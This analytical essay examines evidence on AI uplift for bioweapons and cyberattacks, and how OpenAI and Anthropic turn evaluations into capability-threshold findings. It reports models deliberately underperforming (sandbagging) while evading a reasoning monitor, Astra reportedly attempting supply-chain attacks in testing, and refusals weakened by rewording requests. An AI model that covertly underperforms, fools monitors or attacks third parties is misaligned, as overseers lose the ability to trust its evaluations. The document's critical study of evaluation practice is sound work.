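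Sceptics point to failed weapons programmes such as Aum Shinrikyo's, whose trained staff tried to spread disease in the early 1990s without causing any known deaths. Scientific training was not enough for that group. However, a programme can fail because of bad management or bad choices of material as well as poor laboratory technique, and Aum had no adviser that could answer questions at any hour. The laboratory trial is better evidence because it had a control group, although wrong advice may explain many of the failures there.

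Some of the disagreement is about what "tacit knowledge" means. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which tests hazardous knowledge with written questions, counts the ability to troubleshoot an experiment as a type of tacit knowledge. By that definition, models already have a lot of it, since they outscore virologists on troubleshooting questions. If the term means manual skill, a written test can't measure it. *The WMDP Benchmark* also responds to the objection that materials and equipment are the true bottleneck, arguing that automation and outsourcing may make them easier to obtain and that knowledge can help people get around some of the barriers. This is a reasonable warning about the future, but it doesn't show how far those barriers have fallen.

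An experiment could test the central disagreement by giving one group of novices an expert who could communicate only by text and photographs, and another group an expert in the room. If both groups did equally well, text and photographs would be enough for those tasks, and any worse result with a chatbot would be due to the chatbot itself. If only the expert in the room helped, Brent and McKelvey would be wrong about those tasks.

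### From a benchmark score to the cost of ransomware

Modellers have more data on cybercrime because attacks are common and many victims report their losses. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. In one of them, criminals break into a small or medium-sized company through a public web application, steal and encrypt its data, and demand a ransom. Without AI, the estimated damage is:

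10 groups × 200 attacks per group × 6.4% success × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

The 6.4% is the product of the probabilities of nine steps, including 60% for getting in, 50% for running malicious code and 70% for gaining higher privileges. Statistics on individual steps are rare, so the modellers chose most of these values after reading surveys and incident reports, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed their choices. Their plausible range for getting in was 25% to 90%.

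To estimate how AI changes the chance of getting in, they used BountyBench, a set of real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. The calculation has four stages:

1. The modellers ranked 47 tasks by difficulty, mostly with the help of a language model.
2. They took the best result they knew of. OpenAI's o3 had found five of the flaws, which were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in the ranking. These ranks add up to 113.
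3. They added ranks from the easiest task upwards until the next one would have taken the total past 113. Since 1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105, they treated the AI as able to solve tasks 1 to 14.
4. They asked for the probability that attackers would get in if they had an AI that could solve task 14 and everything easier.

The answers, and their effect on annual damage if nothing else changes, were:

| AI available to attackers | Most likely chance of getting in | 90% range | Annual damage |
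|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 25–90% | $102 million |
| Best of October 2025 | 66% | 18–93% | about $113 million |
| Solves the hardest task | 77% | 25–92% | about $130 million |

The third stage is a crude approximation, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge. The calculation credits o3 with 14 tasks, but o3 had solved only two of them, and it had also solved three that the calculation treats as too hard for it. The fourth stage relies entirely on judgement, because no data link a benchmark score to attackers' success. For the AI of October 2025, the range at this stage alone could put annual damage anywhere from about $30 million to $158 million.

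The 66% and 77% came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Murray and colleagues had play five different cybersecurity experts. They also consulted nine human experts, but only about this kind of attack. The simulated experts' probabilities were close to the humans', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Overall, the humans expected a much larger increase in risk, in some comparisons more than ten times as large.

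The human experts also disagreed about how many new attackers AI would create. Some argued that the hardest part of joining a ransomware gang is not technical, citing LockBit, which asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work without a gang. Higher AI scores on exploit-writing tests do little to resolve this disagreement.

In seven of the nine models, the AI of late 2025 raised the estimated risk. It lowered the estimated risk in the other two, which cover state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues suggest that AI tools may hinder skilled attackers, but also that the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the average. At least part of the apparent fall is therefore probably an artefact of the method.

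All nine models assume that attackers can use the AI without restrictions, and none includes improvements in defence, so they may overstate the increase. They also can't account for AI progress beyond the hardest benchmark task, a limitation that matters more as AI improves. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

### What would confirm or refute the models

The modellers checked the ransomware baseline against known payments. If all ransomware affiliates earned as much as the modelled groups, ransoms would total about $600 million a year, compared with the $813 million that the analysis company Chainalysis counted for 2024. This suggests that the overall scale is plausible, but not that each factor is right, because twice as many attacks with half the success rate would give the same total.

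Researchers could also check a predicted increase against real losses. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage when actual losses show no change, which would be a clear reason to review the model. Smaller predicted increases are harder to test. According to surveys by the security company Sophos, the average ransom payment fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025, and a 10% or 30% increase due to AI could not be detected among changes of that size.

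Individual steps would be easier to test. Researchers could have professional testers attack copies of many different company networks, with and without AI. They would need about 115 networks per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the break-in rate from 60% to 77%, and about 1,000 per group for an increase from 60% to 66%. They should also use several models with different BountyBench scores. If models with higher scores did not break in more often, the assumed link between the benchmark and the risk would be wrong, whatever happened to total losses.

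The epidemic forecasts are nearly impossible to test by waiting. The probability of ten years without such an epidemic would be 97% if the annual risk were 0.3%, and 86% if it were 1.5%. About 250 years without one would be needed to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. A single epidemic would favour the higher figure by 5 to 1, but only if investigators could establish that people had caused it.

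Forecasters can still show their skill on questions that are answered sooner, such as when a model will pass a test or how many novices will finish a laboratory task. The 15 people who best predicted the Active Site results had a median outbreak forecast of 0.18% beforehand and 0.10% afterwards, below the median for the whole group both times. Their accuracy is a reason to give their estimates somewhat more weight, but skill at predicting how novices will do in a laboratory may not carry over to predicting how many people will attempt an attack.

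## How developers turn test results into threshold findings

Risk models leave wide uncertainty, but developers still have to decide before each release which protections a model needs. Most use capability thresholds to do this. A finding that a model has or hasn't reached a threshold is an argument with several steps: defining the dangerous level of capability, choosing tests, running them, judging the results, and setting the protections that follow. A weakness in any step can make the finding wrong.

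### OpenAI's rules

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical model creates a new kind of risk with no ready precedent. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

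OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds", or pass marks, for its automated tests in advance. It can also order deeper studies, such as expert testing or laboratory trials. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can accept or reject.

The group must also use "holistic judgment" about all the evidence, so the pass marks alone do not determine the finding. This is sensible because a test may turn out to be faulty. But it also lets people inside the company depart from the results in either direction, and outsiders can check only the reasoning that the company publishes.

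### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's statements about cyber ability grew stronger over time. In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, OpenAI wrote that it was planning "as though each new model could reach" High, an assumption that was not a claim about any particular model. In February 2026, it deployed the first model it treated as High.

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to everything the model did as an agent. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI announced that it believed Astra met the Critical threshold.

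The second claim needs much more evidence than the first. Suppose that on 7 August reviewers put the chance that Astra was Critical at 30%. They could not rule it out at 30%, or even at 5%. To reach 90%, they would need new evidence 21 times as likely if Astra was Critical as if it was not. A working attack on a real, well-protected browser might be that strong, because a model below the threshold would rarely produce one. OpenAI did not date the individual tests, so outsiders can't tell which ones changed its conclusion.

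### The definition and the evidence for it

A model is Critical in cyber if it can build working zero-day exploits on its own, "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a goal. OpenAI's plain-language account of the finding paraphrases the first condition, so the finding seems to rest mainly on that condition.

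| Part of the definition | Published evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Working zero-day exploits | Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox and took full control of an operating system | Public confirmation by the maintainers |
| All severity levels | Several severe flaws | A breakdown of the exploits by severity |
| Many hardened critical systems | One browser and one operating system | The number of targets tried |
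| No human intervention | Experts supervised only for safety and validation | Full records of the runs |
| A novel attack from start to finish | Nine of Irregular's ten long scenarios solved at least once | A successful attack on a fully hardened target in those tests |

The expert-led assessments are the best evidence. OpenAI gave Astra the targets' source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents. The experts could not suggest ideas or influence the direction of the research, which resolves the earlier doubt about how much they steered the model. Astra produced a working browser attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. The operating-system attack took less than 12 hours.

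The evidence for "many" is the weakest part of the finding. OpenAI gave the browser and the operating system as examples but did not publish how many targets it had tried. Two successes in two attempts would support a much broader claim than two in twenty. On another set of 22 targets, modelled on software that OpenAI uses internally, Astra succeeded against 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol against one. These targets are less convincing examples of hardened systems, because OpenAI does not rely only on that software's own security.

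Irregular's tests are a reason for caution because no attack on a fully hardened target succeeded. But Astra's failure on all seven Elite challenges is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 35%. Irregular also tested without public internet access, which OpenAI's experts allowed, and this may explain part of the difference in results.

There is strong evidence that Astra can attack some hardened systems on its own, but the conclusion that it can attack many was a judgement. AISI's later results on the Zero Energy range give some support to the second condition. Astra got through a hardened network when given only an objective, although nobody was monitoring that network.

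Whether the protections are good enough is a separate question. OpenAI judged that its new safeguards were sufficient, so it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of adversarial cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone making ten such requests to Astra would have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. They would then face filters, monitoring and account checks, so the refusal rate alone isn't enough to judge whether the whole system is safe.

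### A precautionary finding in biology

Astra's biological finding is weaker than its cyber finding. A model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI ran four tests of laboratory troubleshooting. Astra refused some questions, so OpenAI also calculated each score with refusals counted as correct.

| Test | Pass mark | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
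|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four tests on adjusted scores but only two on raw scores. The results differ on the tacit-knowledge test, which has 60 multiple-choice questions. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Astra would have needed to get 10 of those 16 right to reach the pass mark. It was correct on 86% of the questions it answered, so it might well have done so, but the refused questions may have been harder.

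As a precaution, OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High, but it said laboratory studies might change that decision. The tests measure whether a model can troubleshoot on paper. The Active Site trial showed that novices with access to a capable model may still fail in the laboratory.

The definition also compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so a new model could count as High even if it added nothing to the help people can already get from other models. This baseline makes sense if the aim is to limit the total help available from AI, but a High finding does not show that the new model increased the risk.

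### Why a precaution is not proof

A precaution can be right even if the model probably lacks the dangerous ability. If safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent $2 billion in expected harm from a model with the ability, they are worth the cost whenever the chance that the model has it is above 2.5%. A developer that applied them to 20 models, each with a 10% chance of having the ability, would be right to do so every time, but we would expect only two of the models to have it. Anyone who cited the safeguards as proof of the ability would then be wrong about the other 18.

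In an early example, described in its *System card* (2025), Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards, because its tests had not ruled out that the model would give dangerous help with weapons. This decision did not establish that the model could give such help.

A single document can blur the distinction between a precautionary classification and a finding of capability. In the Astra system card's summary of findings, OpenAI wrote that it had determined that Astra "reaches" the High level in biology. A few paragraphs later, it explained that it was treating the model as High as a precaution. A reader who quoted only the summary would present a decision made under uncertainty as a finding about what Astra can do.

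Later readers can compound the error. If a second developer cites Astra's High rating as evidence that models of this kind help novices, and a regulator then cites both companies, the regulator seems to have two findings. Both would rest on the same test results, which the people who ran the tests considered inconclusive.

### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 findings

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known kinds of weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare expert talent needed to develop new ones. Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as having CB-1 capabilities but judges that it falls short of CB-2.

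The safeguards do not match these two levels exactly. Opus 5.5 has broader restrictions than Anthropic's other CB-1 models, which also limit some legitimate biology research. Someone judging by its safeguards might wrongly conclude that Opus 5.5 had reached CB-2.

As its models have improved, Anthropic has become less certain that they fall below the CB-2 threshold. According to *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of its June 2026 system card, the judgement that Mythos 5 was below it was "much less clear" than for earlier models. Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It later judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 was also below CB-2.

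An independent review from September 2026, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, examined how the company reached that conclusion. The company based most of its case on experts' opinions that the model lacked strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. The reviewers thought fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Even if all three had agreed that the model fell short, up to 63% of similar experts might have disagreed, at the 95% confidence level.

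The reviewers also questioned an automated test of RNA sequence design, in which the model might have scored higher with a larger budget. The model had computing hardware and a million tokens, worth about $50. People had two to three hours, which would cost about $300 to $750 in wages at the rates the reviewers used. Overall, the reviewers estimated that people had two to ten times as many resources as the model. They still agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but objected that no outside group had checked the evidence that Anthropic kept private.

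Anthropic's later findings depend on comparisons between models. It placed Claude Sonnet 5.5 below CB-2 because Sonnet is less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests. For Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, it used only automated tests in this area and concluded that the model was well below Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. Comparing models saves expensive expert time, and a weaker model should generally be less dangerous. But if Anthropic was wrong about the stronger models, the comparisons cannot show that the weaker ones are below the threshold. Haiku 5.5 also beat Mythos 5.1 on one part of one biology test, so a model that is weaker overall may be stronger at a particular skill.

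Developers can also change what a threshold means. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to focus on help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the newer wording, a model meets the threshold only if it can substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but a model that made a competent team much faster without replacing a leading specialist might have met the old wording and not the new one. Anthropic's description of what Mythos 5 could do for well-resourced attackers is close to that case.

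### The 2025 critique

In 2025 critics argued that developers' reports mostly did not support their claims that models were safe. OpenAI's o3, for instance, matched or beat experts on several biology tests, but the company concluded that its models were only close to the High threshold. It did not explain what result would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind reported scores on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them to human scores.

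The critics also thought that developers were not getting their models to perform as well as they could. Anthropic got 0.24 from a newer model on a set of AI research tasks where METR had got 0.51 from an older one. Google DeepMind's score on another research test rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only one of seven companies, Anthropic, had reported a trial of what people could do with its models. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days writing a plan. The groups were too small to rule out a substantial effect.

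OpenAI's 2026 report on Astra addresses part of this critique by publishing the pass marks for biology and explaining where they came from. For the High level, three of the four marks are set at about the 80th percentile of expert scores. For the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction, and Astra fell short on all of them. OpenAI chose those marks partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and it acknowledged that setting them was difficult.

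OpenAI published scores on six automated cyber tests but did not say what score would count as Critical. It also reported that Astra's 78% on a test of debugging AI research was below the High mark for self-improvement, but did not state that mark in the text.

OpenAI now does more to draw out its models' abilities. For the Critical biology tests, it also used versions of Astra trained not to refuse. However, it found a new reason to doubt low scores, which is that a model can underperform deliberately without being caught. When OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on a test of hazardous knowledge, both dropped from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that read their reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, but nearly all of Sol's.

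OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly. It had to ask Astra to underperform in the experiment, so the result does not show that Astra held back on the biology tests. But one of Astra's Critical biology scores was 0.528, below the mark of 0.600. If Astra had held back by the same proportion as in the experiment, its true score would have been about 0.65. This doubt affects only findings that a model falls below a threshold, because a model cannot fake a working exploit by underperforming.

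Anthropic's CB-2 findings address less of the critique because they rely on a small group's opinion, which is hard to turn into a pass mark. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi supported releasing that model but thought Anthropic's process "is breaking down" and was not on track to reliably get the right answer for later models. As models reach top scores on automated tests, the findings depend more on experts, whose work is slow and hard for outsiders to repeat.

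### Who gains from a finding

A developer can gain from understating a danger. A Critical finding brings delays, security costs and restrictions that annoy customers, while competitors may continue to release models. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for weeks, and warned that its new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Its framework also allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and that OpenAI's safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI therefore also has an interest in how people judge its rivals' models.

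Developers can also benefit from overstating a danger. A model that can break into well-protected software sounds powerful to investors and to companies that want to buy it for defence. A dramatic finding can make a developer seem responsible, or support its case for regulations that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

The burdens that come with a Critical finding make OpenAI's somewhat more credible, since a company would rarely accept them just for publicity. But OpenAI had already accepted many of them on 7 August, when it could not yet rule out the ability. By 1 September it was almost ready to release Astra, and the positive finding probably added little further delay.

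The two incentives can also affect different parts of one announcement. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI's launch announcement presented Astra as much better behaved than Sol but left out independent findings that weakened this comparison. OpenAI included them in the longer system card. A product that seems both more powerful and better behaved is easier to sell, so readers should check the two claims separately. Socket is a security vendor, so it also stands to gain from attention to such attacks.

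### What to demand of a finding

A reader who wants to rely on a threshold finding should look for the following:

- **The exact threshold.** The developer should give the full wording and mark any changes since its last finding. A summary is often looser than the definition. OpenAI's framework requires zero-day exploits "without human intervention", but its summary describes a model that works without a person "guiding each step".
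- **The strength of the claim.** "Has the ability", "may have the ability" and "treated as having the ability" need different evidence, and the developer should use the same phrase throughout.
- **A result that would have changed the conclusion.** For an automated test, this is a pass mark set in advance. For expert judgement, it could be the number of experts who would have had to disagree.
- **All the attempts.** For a claim that a model can attack many systems, the developer should publish the number of targets it tried and the number of failures. It can do this without naming the software.
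- **Evidence that low scores are real.** The developer should show how scores change with a larger budget, test a version that doesn't refuse, and report what it did to detect deliberate underperformance.
- **The experts' individual judgements.** Readers need to know how many experts took part, what they were asked and how much they disagreed.
- **An outside check of the private evidence.** The reviewers should have enough time and access to reach their own conclusion. SecureBio had a week with pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, and three of its experts spent about 22 hours questioning them. That was enough to find that rewording a request could weaken the models' refusals, but SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around the safeguards.
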